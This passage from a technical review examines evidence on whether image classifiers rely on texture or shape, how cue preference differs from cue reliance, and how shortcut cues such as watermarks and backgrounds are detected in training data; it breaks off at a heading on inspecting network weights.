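A texture bias could come from the architecture or from the training data. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every image in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, using a faster style-transfer method. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an object's texture does not predict its label, but most of its outline remains.

They checked this with BagNets, networks that can use only small patches of an image and ignore how the patches fit together. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five answers for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10 percent of the stylised ones, even after it was trained on them. ResNet-50, which has no such limit, fell only from 92.9 to 79 percent.

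The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 81 percent on the cue-conflict pictures, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50. The architecture was the same, so the texture bias must have come largely from the training data. Familiarity with style-transferred images might account for some of the increase, but the network trained on stylised images also gave more shape answers than the ordinary one on the cut-out textures, which involve no style transfer.

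Geirhos and colleagues also proposed that relying on shape makes a network more robust, because noise and bad weather disturb surfaces more than outlines. The evidence is mixed. The network trained only on stylised images did better than the ordinary network on most of the distortions in their own tests. But on a standard collection of 15 kinds of image corruption, the stylised-only network had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both stylised and ordinary images lowered the score to 69.3. Variety in the training images may have helped more than the use of shape.

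Hermann and colleagues showed that a network can acquire a shape bias from ordinary photographs. Standard training on ImageNet cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop often destroys the outline of a dog but leaves plenty of fur. When they cropped from the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, and it also rose in the three other networks they tested. They then used larger random crops, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer. These changes raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 62.2 percent, though its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent.

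Changing the architecture had less effect. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention gave a shape bias of 20.2 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the original. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the primate visual pathway, reached 20.3 percent. Convolutional networks also had no difficulty learning shape when the labels required it. Hermann and colleagues trained two of them on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

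Unlike most work on shape bias, the study also reports how often each kind of answer occurred. The table shows results for two pairs of ResNet-50s on the cue-conflict pictures. The "rotation" network first learned to identify a photograph's orientation, then learned ImageNet's labels on top of those features.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
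| Ordinary | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| All augmentations, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary, final layer retrained | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| Rotation, final layer retrained | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

Augmentation more than tripled the number of shape answers. Rotation training left that number almost unchanged, but raised the shape bias by ten points because the network recognised fewer textures. The shape bias in the last column rose in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether training taught the network to use shape.

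### Two quantities that can diverge

A shape bias measures cue preference, that is, which of two cues the model follows when they point to different answers. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, the preference for shape is

preference = *S* / (*S* + *T*)

where *S* and *T* are the numbers of shape and texture answers. Cue reliance is how much performance is lost when a cue is removed or weakened. If *A* is the accuracy on normal images and *A*₋ the accuracy without the cue, reliance can be expressed as a share of the original accuracy:

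reliance = (*A* − *A*₋) / *A*

It is tempting to treat these as two ways of measuring the same thing. A small invented example shows why they aren't.

A hypothetical network adds up votes for each class and chooses the class with the most. If it detects an object's shape, the class matching that shape gets 2 votes, and if it detects the texture, the class matching that texture gets 3. If it detects neither, it gives a wrong answer. Shape is visible in all of 100 test photographs, but texture is visible in only 30, because in the others the object is too smooth or too far away.

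| Images | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary photographs | Right class: 2 or 5 | 100 correct |
| The same, texture removed | Right class: 2 | 100 correct |
| The same, shape removed | Right class: 3 in 30 photographs, 0 in 70 | 30 correct |
| 100 cue-conflict pictures, texture visible in all | Shape class: 2; texture class: 3 | 100 texture answers |

The network's preference for shape is 0 / (0 + 100), or zero. Its reliance on shape is (100 − 30) / 100, or 70 percent, and its reliance on texture is zero. Someone who had seen only the cue-conflict results would conclude that the network recognises objects by texture and might train it to use texture less, which would not improve its accuracy on the photographs.

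Preference and reliance differ here because the cue-conflict pictures always include a clear texture and the photographs usually don't. A test of reliance can also miss a cue when another cue is enough on its own. If texture were visible in all 100 photographs, removing only shape or only texture would not reduce accuracy, so reliance would be zero for both, even though the network would fail completely if both were removed. It therefore helps to remove cues together as well as one at a time.

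A network can strongly prefer texture and still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50. The probe identified the shape category of a cue-conflict picture with 66.2 percent accuracy and the texture category with 80.9 percent. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode than texture, at 77.9 percent against 65.6, even though AlexNet's own answers favoured texture.

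### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment and proposed measuring cue reliance instead of cue preference.

Style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour as well as texture, so a picture of a boat made with a "chair texture" contains recognisable parts of chairs. A "chair" answer could therefore come from the shape of those parts.

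It also spreads the texture across the background, whereas the shape occupies only the object, so a network that pools evidence over the whole image receives more evidence for the texture class. The 2018 cut-out control supports this objection, because the networks' texture bias weakened when the texture was confined to the object.

The last objection concerns the human participants, who clicked on silhouette icons to answer. The silhouettes may have nudged anyone who was unsure towards the shape. This could have raised the human score, but it does not affect the networks' results.

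For their own test, Burgert and colleagues selected 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways. To suppress global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid of patches and shuffled them. To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose patches were about 37 pixels wide. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. This smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges sharp. To suppress colour, they converted the photographs to grey. Twenty people took the same test, again seeing each picture for a fifth of a second, but chose from written category names.

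The table gives accuracy on altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. Subtracting a figure from 100 gives the reliance on the altered cue.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
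| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy without much texture and only 28 percent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias but depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this dependence. The vision transformer and the modern ResNet-50 had very similar profiles, so attention does not seem to explain the reduction.

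The 28 percent figure is a difficulty for the simplest version of the texture account. Fur and elephant skin are still visible in a patch 37 pixels wide, so a network that classified animals by texture alone should have done fairly well on shuffled patches.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with global shape, and they counted a crowd of bottles as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would have counted as texture in 2018. The new data provide little evidence about global shape, because shuffling nine large patches, each big enough to contain a dog's whole head, reduced people's accuracy by only 3.5 percent.

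Cue reliance also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and satellite images. The networks trained on medical images depended more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs, and the ones trained on satellite images depended most on texture. Fields and residential districts appear mostly as textures from above, so relying on texture there is hardly a fault.

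### Do the suppression results hold up?

Comparing how much a network relies on texture and on shape requires removing a similar amount of each. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue their removal methods left in 800 ImageNet photographs.

| Alteration | Texture score left | Shape score left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Box blur (a plain average of neighbouring pixels) | 19% | 36% |
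| Shuffling, 6 by 6 patches | 100% | 18% |

The bilateral filter left about half the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The network may have kept 80 percent of its accuracy on the filtered images because the remaining texture was enough. A stronger filter wouldn't settle whether it was, since box blur removes most of the shape along with most of the texture.

The texture and shape scores are also not in comparable units. The texture score combines local variation in brightness with the share of fine detail in the image. The shape score measures how well edges match those at the same positions in the original. Even if both scores had fallen by the same percentage, it would be hard to say that texture and shape had been reduced equally. Burgert and colleagues also cap the texture score at 100 percent, which hides the increase that the sharp new edges between shuffled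 patches should cause.

One could calibrate the doses by how much they lower people's accuracy. The bilateral filter lowered people's accuracy by 2.1 percent and the standard ResNet-50's by 20.5 percent, about ten times as much. Shuffling 36 patches lowered them by 23.7 and 72.4 percent, a factor of three. Judged by these ratios, the network differs from people most when texture is missing. Judged by subtraction, it differs most when local shape is missing, by 49 points against 18. The factor of ten is shaky because people were so close to perfect on filtered photographs, but subtraction isn't obviously the better choice.

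Shuffling also adds something that was not in the photograph, namely a grid of straight lines where unrelated patches meet. To measure the effect of the grid, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled picture and laid them over the original. They did this for grids of 2, 4 and 8 patches a side, though not for the 6 by 6 grid used in the main experiment. With 8 by 8 patches the relative accuracies were:

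| | Grid lines only | Patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91% | 35% |

They correctly concluded that the lines alone don't explain the results. But the lines alone lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about half as much as the full shuffle did, and lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with modern training by about two thirds as much. The lines also interrupt some contours, so a little of this drop comes from lost shape information. For these two networks, a good part of the apparent reliance on local shape could be sensitivity to grid lines. The lines hardly affected ConvNeXtV2, so its result is more trustworthy.

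Modern training might also help simply by making the network familiar with images like those in the test. The recipe for the better ResNet-50 includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. A network trained this way has seen many images with broken contours and abrupt straight borders. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities may affect their results. Some of the improvement from 28 to 62 percent may come from this familiarity.

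The selected photographs were mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. In such photographs, several cues probably point clearly to the right answer, so removing one reduces accuracy only slightly. The results for all of ImageNet fit this. Averaged over its 1,000 classes, the network kept 62 percent of its accuracy under texture suppression and 24 percent under local shape suppression. The selection isn't the only difference, however, because telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder than telling 16 apart. Suppressing local shape still reduced accuracy more than suppressing texture in 88 percent of classes, but the network does rely on texture, since it lost 38 percent of its accuracy when only half the texture was removed.

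The selection may also bias comparisons against ResNet-50. If one picks photographs because a network happens to be very confident about them, almost any change will lower that confidence. Other architectures had no part in the selection, so their starting confidence isn't inflated in the same way. This could make ResNet-50 look too fragile compared with other networks, though it should matter less when comparing two cues in the same network.

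A scoring rule adds to the gap between networks and people. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if its confidence in the category exceeded 0.5, but applied no such threshold to people. When they took each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36 percent under local shape suppression, up from 28, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75 percent, up from 65 and almost the human figure. They describe the two sets of results as nearly identical, and the order of the cues is unchanged, but the scoring rule accounts for most of the gap between ConvNeXtV2 and people.

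The ranking of local shape above texture for a standard ResNet-50 is plausible but uncertain. The claim that texture hardly matters is even weaker.

### Showing each cue separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches and offer their own benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. They first tested whether people could recognise the cues in cue-conflict pictures. Twenty-two people tried to name both categories in each picture and got the shape right 78 percent of the time and the texture 42 percent. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, so people often disagreed with each other about the texture. The 42 percent is higher than the 14.2 percent in the earlier data, perhaps because Kim and colleagues showed people examples beforehand, but texture was still harder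 to recognise than shape, which makes the comparison between the two cues uneven.

They also found that the cues overlap. Classes that are easy to recognise from texture in the cue-conflict pictures tend to be somewhat easier to recognise from pure shape images too, which shouldn't happen if the textures contained no shape.

Another problem is the restriction to 16 categories. If a network's first choice for a picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it gets credit for "cat", because rabbits aren't among the permitted categories. Across a range of convolutional networks, the top answer matched the shape in 4 percent of cue-conflict pictures when all of ImageNet's labels counted, and in 20 percent with the restriction. For texture, the figures were 21 and 30 percent. The restriction therefore makes the networks look much better at recognizing these pictures than they are. For an ordinary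 ResNet-50, though, it makes little difference to the share of shape matches among all shape and texture matches, which was 22 percent with the restriction and just under 20 without it.

Kim and colleagues object mainly to the ratio used to measure shape bias. A model that recognises the shape in 8 percent of pictures and the texture in 2 percent has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80 percent, even though it can barely use either cue. A model that recognises the shape in 80 percent and the texture in 20 percent gets the same score.

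REFINED-BIAS avoids cue conflict by showing shape and texture in separate images. For shape, Kim and colleagues cut out the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they rearrange patches taken from inside the object, where there is no outline. The 6,000 images show shapes from ten classes with a distinctive form, such as hourglasses, and textures from ten classes with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. People recognised 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

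The score for each cue is the mean reciprocal rank. For every image, one finds the position *r* of the correct label among all the labels the network could give, and averages 1/*r*:

score = (1/*N*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

where *N* is the number of images. If the correct label comes first, second and hundredth in three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Plain accuracy would give 0.33 and would treat second place and hundredth place alike. Kim and colleagues call this score "sensitivity", but it measures how well a network can use a cue on its own, which is different from feature sensitivity.

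The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it showed almost no preference. BagNet-9 is a good check on the method because its architecture limits it to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which prevents it from using large shapes. As expected, it scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture.

The separate scores also show cases where the ratio is misleading. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. On cue-conflict pictures, networks trained this way gained more shape preference than networks trained specifically to use shape. Yet one of the most heavily trained scored 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture on REFINED-BIAS, so it used both cues less well than the standard network. Networks trained on mixtures of images improved on both cues, with one rising to 0.83 for shape and 0.67 for texture. Among ResNet-50s with different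 training, higher scores on both cues went with higher ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that training a network not to use texture is a poor way to improve it.

To validate the REFINED-BIAS benchmark, Kim and colleagues listed four families of training that they expected to favour shape and one, adversarial training, that they expected to favour neither cue. The benchmark gave the expected result for all five. They then applied the same test to the suppression method of Burgert and colleagues. That method showed a shift towards texture after training designed to promote shape, and a strong effect of adversarial training where they expected none.

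The unexpected result counts against the suppression method only if the expectations are right. If adversarial training does alter which cues a network uses, the result would support the method. Kim and colleagues also object that the method relies on ratios. It does, but Burgert and colleagues divide by the same network's original accuracy, which they report and which lies between 86 and 95 percent for every network, so large differences in ability between networks can't go unnoticed as they can with shape bias. The objection that the method doesn't deal fully with fine-grained texture is fairer, since the bilateral filter leaves so much of it in the image.

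REFINED-BIAS also has a weakness, because its results depend on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the validation with less distinctive classes, none of the four families showed a significant shift towards shape, and adversarial training did show a significant effect. They take this as a reason to use distinctive classes, but it also means that the findings may not extend to the many objects whose outline and surface are both unremarkable.

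A network's shape score comes from hourglasses and its texture score from strawberries, so comparing the two cues also means comparing different objects. The shape images are white contours on black, the sort of unfamiliar image that led Geirhos and colleagues to abandon line drawings. Convolutional networks' top answer was still correct for 46 percent of these images, but a high shape score could partly reflect an ability to handle unfamiliar images.

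The benchmark measures what a network can do with only one cue, not preference or reliance as defined here. The invented voting network would answer correctly every time from shape alone, and also from a clear texture alone. Its two perfect scores would not show that the network follows texture whenever the two cues conflict, or that it needs shape for most photographs.

The 2018 finding still accurately describes what happens in cue-conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 22.2 percent, almost exactly matching the original 22.1. But the inference that such networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture has not held up.

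### Conditions for a valid image manipulation

The same difficulties arise for any altered image. Suppose a model calls the tan cow on the beach a camel, and a researcher repaints the cow's coat black and white to test whether the coat caused the error.

The alteration has to change the intended cue. Most people couldn't name the textures in the cue-conflict pictures, so the researcher should show people the repainted coat on its own and ask what they see. If they see a muddy brown, an unchanged answer from the model doesn't show whether it relies on the intended cue.

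The edit also has to leave the other cues unchanged. Black patches on a white coat add edges, which are new local shapes. The patches may also hide the line of the back, which is where a camel's hump would be. If the model now answers "cow", the cause could be the colour, the pattern or the hidden back line. Rendering a three-dimensional model of a cow would help, because software can replace the surface and keep the geometry, pose and lighting fixed. With a photograph, the researcher can at least compare the edges before and after the edit, and try several coats that have little in common except that they aren't tan.

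Comparing two cues requires changing them by comparable amounts. Completely repainting the coat while only slightly tinting the sand would make any model look more sensitive to coats. Changes to coats and beaches have no common unit, so testing each at a single strength is not enough. It is better to vary both in steps, from barely visible to total, and compare the model's full response curves. Human performance can serve as a reference if the changes are strong enough for people to make some mistakes.

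Finally, the alteration must not change the answer merely by making the image unfamiliar. A model may stop answering "camel" because the edited region has odd borders or an unnatural sheen. Burgert and colleagues set a good precedent for testing this by laying grid lines over intact photographs. The equivalent here is to repaint the coat its original tan with the same editing tool. If that alone changes the answer, the editing is responsible, and the black-and-white version provides no evidence about coats.

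## Shortcuts learned from the training data

A careful edit can show that a model uses a cue, but using a cue isn't necessarily a fault. A person who sees a blurred animal in a green field will also guess "cow" before "camel", and will usually be right. To call a cue a shortcut, one has to show that it predicts the label in the training data, that the model uses it, and that it no longer predicts the label where people intend to use the model.

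### The watermark on the cartons

ImageNet's "carton" class, which covers cardboard boxes, is an unusually clear case. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many of its training photographs have a Chinese watermark across the middle naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. The watermark therefore predicts the label in training.

None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has a watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of photographs overall. Heatmaps of the image regions that most affect the network's output also highlighted the watermark in the training photographs. These results made the watermark a plausible cause of the errors, but cartons might just be hard to recognise.

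To test whether networks use the watermark, Li and colleagues laid a transparent one over every photograph in the validation set. It repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", so it didn't match the text in the training photographs. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | All classes | Cartons only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | −17.3 | +52 |
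| ResNet-50, trained with CutMix | −14.8 | +22 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | −8.7 | +34 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | −4.4 | +12 |

The drop in accuracy across all classes is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the gain on cartons, because a watermark also covers part of the object. When watermarks were added to all photographs, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Most of the newly misclassified photographs were therefore probably given other wrong labels. The gain on cartons is much harder to explain without a shortcut, since the network's accuracy on them rose from 48 to 88 percent even though covering part of a box should make it harder to recognise.

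The evidence for CLIP is weaker. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a gain of 12 points is six photographs. This version's average probability of "carton" on those 50 photographs rose by less than two points. It rose by 12 to 14 points in two other versions, which were trained on a public web collection in which Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons.

The watermark also meets the last condition, because a watermark in an ordinary photograph is not evidence of a cardboard box. But the same cue might work well for a company that only sorted pictures from those factories' websites.

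### Suspected shortcuts that turn out to be something else

A cue can lower a classifier's accuracy even if it didn't predict the class in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, paired ten artificial textures with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and laid one texture over each picture. In one version of the training set, the texture matched the object's class 10 percent of the time, as expected by chance. Classifiers trained on this version got 65.9 percent of pictures right without a texture and 56.9 percent right with a texture paired with a different class.

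The texture caused the nine-point loss by interfering with recognition, without drawing the wrong answers toward its own class as a shortcut would. The classifiers named the texture's class in 4.9 percent of the pictures, close to the 4.8 percent expected if the 43.1 percent of wrong answers had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

Finding that a cue predicts the label in the training data doesn't show that a model uses it. On chest X-rays, for example, a hospital's printed tag predicts disease if that hospital treats most of the severe cases, but a model trained on those X-rays may not use the tag. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that removed such cues, including hospital tags, and found that models for diagnosing COVID-19 then did much worse.

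*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on chest X-rays and found that they did adequately only at coarse detection. Accuracy dropped steeply when the models had to judge the outline of a lesion or describe its attributes. This result alone doesn't show whether the models rely on a shortcut. They might be detecting disease from something other than the lesion, or they might see the lesion only roughly. One could test this by covering the lesion in one copy of the X-ray and an equal area of healthy tissue in another. A model that still reports the disease with the lesion covered must be using something else.

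The hardest condition to check is whether the cue fails where people intend to use the model. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial marks, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the animal 95 percent of the time. The networks reached 99.2 percent accuracy on new pictures with the same marks, while the animals alone were enough for only about 73 percent. If the marks stayed this reliable in use, ignoring them would lower accuracy by about 26 points with no benefit.

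No analysis of the training data can settle whether a cue will stay reliable because, as Alavi explains, two different causal processes can produce exactly the same data but differ in which cue remains reliable. Judging a cue also requires knowing how the pictures were produced and where the model will be used. For instance, sand is a legitimate cue for camels when a wildlife camera is in a desert where camels pass and cows never do. It becomes a shortcut when a ranger moves the camera to a beach with cattle.

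### Predictivity and availability

Two properties of a cue help explain why a network would use a watermark when the box is in plain view. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls them predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input, and it includes anything that makes a network use the cue more than its predictivity would justify.

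The two are hard to separate in photographs, so Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could change one while keeping the other fixed.

1. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two numbers, *z*ₛ for the potential shortcut and *z*꜀ for the "core" cue that the network ought to use. Both numbers tend to have the same sign as the label, and predictivity is the probability that they do:

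   predictivity = P(*y* = sign(*z*))

2. The core cue has a predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut's predictivity varies, but never exceeds that of the core cue.
3. The network doesn't see the two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, made by multiplying each cue by its own random direction **w** and an amplification α, then adding the results:

   **x** = αₛ*z*ₛ**w**ₛ + α꜀*z*꜀**w**꜀

Raising αₛ makes the shortcut larger in the input, and so more available, without changing how often it is right.

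Some use of the less predictive cue is justified. When its predictivity is 0.85 and the two cues have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, as in the experiment, the best possible classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. It is right 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the core cue alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as how closely a network's decisions follow the shortcut rather than the core cue, minus the same quantity for the best classifier. This measure is closer to cue preference than to cue reliance, because the cues disagree in many of the test examples.

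When both cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available cue. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it.

A mathematical analysis of such a network predicts that it is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and strength μ, where strength increases with predictivity. For a core cue with predictivity 0.9 and a shortcut with predictivity 0.85, the strengths are 1.28 and 1.04, so the shortcut has more influence once its amplification is more than 1.28 / 1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the core cue. The experiments on depth used an amplification ratio of 64. The derivation assumes a very wide network with one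 hidden layer and very little variation within each class, and it approximates the effect of the activation function. It predicts the direction of the bias but does not usefully estimate its size.

In images, a feature can be more available to a network simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, and ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds and textures usually cover more of a photograph than the object's outline does, which may partly explain why networks use them so readily.

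Hermann and colleagues also tested networks on telling landbirds from waterbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for a statistically optimal classifier. By itself, this shows only that the network used the background too much, and calling the background "available" would just rename the result. Stronger evidence that availability matters is that accuracy on these birds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches of the background or its colour.

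A similar test on celebrity photographs is a less convincing example of shortcut learning. The label was "attractive" and the suspected shortcut was smiling. If the labelers found smiling faces more attractive, smiling is part of what the label means.

### How reliable the cue is during training

How well a cue predicts the class can change during training, for example when a company trains a general model further on its own pictures. Park and colleagues investigated whether a cue's reliability early in training affects how much a model relies on it later. They define "early cue precision" as the probability *p* that the texture laid over a picture matches the object's class, either early in learning or while fitting a classifier on top of an existing model.

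The largest part of their CIFAR-10 study used existing models, including ResNet-50, CLIP and a vision transformer, with raw pixels as a baseline. They kept each model fixed and trained a linear probe on its outputs. The figures are averages over test images whose texture belongs to the wrong class.

| Texture matches object in training | Named the object | Named the texture's class |
|---|---|---|
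| 10% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The probes' predictions changed most when the share of training pictures whose texture conflicted with the label fell from a quarter to zero. At a quarter, the probes still predicted the object more often than the texture's class, but at zero they nearly always predicted the texture's class. Without conflicting pictures, object and texture predict the label equally well, so the training data don't favor the object.

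Degrading the training pictures did not help. When the texture in those pictures perfectly matched the object, the probes identified the object in only 5.6 percent of pictures where the two conflicted.

These results show that a cue's reliability matters, but they don't show whether its reliability *early* in training matters, because the probes had only one period of training. To test timing, Park and colleagues trained whole networks in two stages, first with a chosen value of *p* and then on pictures in which the texture predicted the label much more strongly. After the first stage, networks trained with *p* at 10 percent named the object in 30.5 percent of conflicting pictures, compared with 8.8 percent for those trained with *p* at 75 percent. One pass through the second set of pictures reduced these figures to 4.7 and 0.2 percent. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture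 every time.

The early advantage was therefore real but short-lived. More of it remained in an experiment with textured handwritten digits. After one pass, a small convolutional network correctly named 63.3 percent of conflicting digits if its first stage had been at 25 percent, and 12.5 percent if it had been at 75 percent. All the textures were artificial, so these numbers may not apply to cues that occur naturally in photographs. For anyone adapting an existing model, the more useful result is that a reliable shortcut in the new data can quickly undo earlier training.

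Exceptions to a correlation don't always teach a network that the cue is irrelevant. *DiagViB-6*, a benchmark by Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), includes a task in which a network must recognise coloured digits. In training, every 2 is blue, while 3s and 4s appear in both red and green. A person would infer from the 3s and 4s that colour is irrelevant, and would recognise a red 2. The networks of the time made this kind of inference only to a limited extent. They did better when the training data included a few direct exceptions, such as an occasional red 2.

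Architecture probably affects how easily a network learns a shortcut, but the evidence is inconsistent. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added a small white square to images, in a different place for each class. Convolutional networks relied on the square least and vision transformers most. However, the paper's abstract and results contradict each other on whether transformers are more susceptible with or without information about each patch's position. Park and colleagues found strong shortcut learning in both kinds of network.

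### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Confirming that a model uses one shortcut doesn't rule out others. To study several at once, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a car against a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95 percent of the pictures. The object, such as a fire hydrant for the city or a cow for the country, also matches in 95 percent. Both match in 90.25 percent of the pictures, and both conflict with the car in only 0.25 percent.

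Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls when only the background conflicts, when only the object does, and when both do. They concluded that many methods for removing one shortcut increase a network's reliance on the other, a problem they compared to Whac-A-Mole.

Alavi offers a different explanation, in which the network need not give the other shortcut any more weight. In this simplified model, each cue adds or subtracts a vote. If a cue is right with probability *u*, its vote is

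vote = ln(*u* / (1 − *u*))

In an invented example based on UrbanCars, the car itself indicates the right answer 90 percent of the time, which gives it a log-odds score of 2.20. The background and the object each indicate the right answer 95 percent of the time, so each scores 2.94. The network adds the scores of cues that point to the right answer, subtracts the scores of those that point to the wrong one, and answers correctly when the total is positive. Suppose training then makes the network stop using the object.

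| Picture | Total using all three cues | Total ignoring the object |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background conflicts | 2.20 − 2.94 + 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14 |
| Both conflict | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.68 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |

The network now fails when only the background conflicts. It gives the background the same weight as before, but the object no longer happens to cancel the background's misleading effect. Performance on the worst kind of picture has still improved, from −3.68 to −0.74, but the answer remains wrong.

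To test this on more realistic pictures, Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds as a second shortcut, then trained networks on copies with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark conflicted with the bird. Randomising the watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on pictures where only the background conflicted. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5 percent to 93.4 with random backgrounds, 85.8 with random watermarks and 98.2 with both.

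The pattern fits the voting model well, but the shortcuts were artificial. Alavi also used AI tools to draft the proofs and to design and run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable. The result does not rule out the explanation that Li and colleagues prefer. A real network may also learn to give the remaining shortcut more weight, and a larger fall in accuracy is compatible with both accounts.

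The carton results don't settle whether training against texture made the network depend more on watermarks. When the watermark appeared, accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points for the network trained on stylised images and by 40 for the standard ResNet-50. But the 12-point difference is only six photographs, and across all classes the watermark harmed the network trained on stylised images less than the standard one.

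When a network learns several shortcuts, each one is also harder to detect. In another of Alavi's experiments, eight artificial marks all predicted whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. Changing one mark rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still predicted the original one. A search for marks that changed the answer found none in three of five runs. Measuring how much each mark shifted the network's score, even when the answer stayed the same, revealed all eight.

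Most tests of a repaired model cover only shortcuts researchers already know about. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, passing such a test doesn't show that the model now uses meaningful features.

### Looking for shortcuts in a network's weights

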